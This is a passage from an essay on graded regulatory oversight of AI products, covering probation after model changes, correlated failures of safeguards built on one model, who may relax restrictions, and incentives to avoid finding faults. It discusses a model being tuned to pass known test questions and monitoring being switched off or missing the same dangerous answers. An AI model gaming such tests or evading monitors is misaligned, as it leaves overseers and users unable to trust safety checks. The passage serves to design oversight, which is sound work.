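| Critical | Review | Retest | Evidence no longer valid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

The probation period could restart only if the evidence is no longer valid, pause during a retest, and otherwise continue. For the medicine assistant, it would restart after a change to the underlying model but continue after a change of font.

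A company could get around this by splitting a major change into ten patches. Srivastava acknowledges that the table does not deal with accumulated patches and suggests a limit on them. The size of a change is also hard to judge in advance, because altering one sentence in a system's instructions can change thousands of answers. A safer method is to put the same few thousand questions to the old and new versions and restart the probation period if the answers to safety questions differ noticeably. The company should not know all the questions, or it could tune the new version to pass them.

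### Whether one product's fault affects others on the same model

A travel-vaccine assistant that runs on the same model as the medicine assistant may share its confusion about weights, but only if that fault comes from the model.

Srivastava grades a whole configuration, which includes the model and its instructions, tools, data and safeguards. This is a reason not to apply one product's bad grade to another product that uses the same model, since the model may be safe in a product that checks doses separately but unsafe in one that doesn't. In OpenAI's early experiments, its standard instructions greatly reduced attacks outside a task's limits, which also suggests that a model's behavior depends on its configuration.

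But products that share a model can also fail together, and so can their safeguards. Suppose one safeguard misses 10% of dangerous answers and another misses 20%. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the same answer 2% of the time. If both rely on the same model, the figure could be as high as 10%, because the second safeguard might miss everything the first misses.

The best answer is to move the other products built on the same model to grade 2 and no further. Their companies then have 14 days to test for the fault, and a product that passes returns to grade 1 at once. Before the move, engineers should reproduce the fault in the model without the first product's instructions. Otherwise, one complaint about a popular model could put thousands of products under watch, and their owners would soon stop taking the grade seriously. The model's developer should write the test and give it to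 every company, since a clinic with two programmers cannot design its own.

### Who decides

Caputo and colleagues call the choice of levels an important political question that governments were leaving to AI companies. A system's developers know it best and can act within minutes, but they lose money when its grade drops. An outside authority has less to lose, but it may lack the staff and may hesitate to act, as bank supervisors did with Silicon Valley Bank.

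Under Kang's scheme, an anomaly leads to stricter treatment without anybody's approval, but relaxing that treatment requires the consent of a department that did not write the code. Srivastava similarly requires that, where serious harm is possible, the person who approves a system be neither its business owner nor its evaluator. A team may not verify its own repairs.

In the five-grade scheme, any engineer on duty should be able to downgrade a system, but upgrading it should require the agreement of someone outside the company. The regulator would set the numbers in the table and settle disputes within a fixed time. If the regulator misses that deadline, the system should stay in the worse grade until the dispute is settled. This is hard on a company with a sound product, so the deadline should be short.

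Outside assessors are becoming available. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Assessing a model does not in itself give them the power to restrict it, but they could confirm a repair much faster than an agency starting from nothing.

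### Whether the rule discourages looking for faults

A company can stay in grade 1 by finding no problems, which is easiest if it doesn't look for them. Outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators discovered 95% of the 480 incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues studied. That figure is probably too high for AI incidents in general, because a public database misses the problems that companies find and fix quietly. Even so, outsiders learned of many public failures before the company reported noticing them.

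A company can save money by not looking for faults in its product. Suppose it loses $1 million if it finds a fault and restricts the product, and outsiders would discover the same fault one time in five. If an outside discovery also costs $1 million, not looking costs the company only $200,000 on average. Looking becomes cheaper only if an outside discovery costs more than $5 million. If random audits raise the chance of discovery to one in two, the threshold falls to $2 million. Lawsuits and lost customers may already supply part of that sum, while the cost of monitoring raises the threshold.

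Heavy penalties alone would be unfair to a company that searched honestly and missed something. The penalty should therefore depend on whether the company did the monitoring it promised, and the first report should lead only to grade 2, which leaves the product on sale.

Srivastava's treatment of silence goes further, because a company that has to show every 180 days that its monitoring would have caught a fault cannot keep a good grade by switching the monitoring off. An auditor can test the monitoring by planting a few dangerous answers in the logs and counting how many the company finds. Precautionary capability levels work in the same way, since a developer that skips the difficult tests cannot rule out the higher level and has to apply the stricter safeguards.
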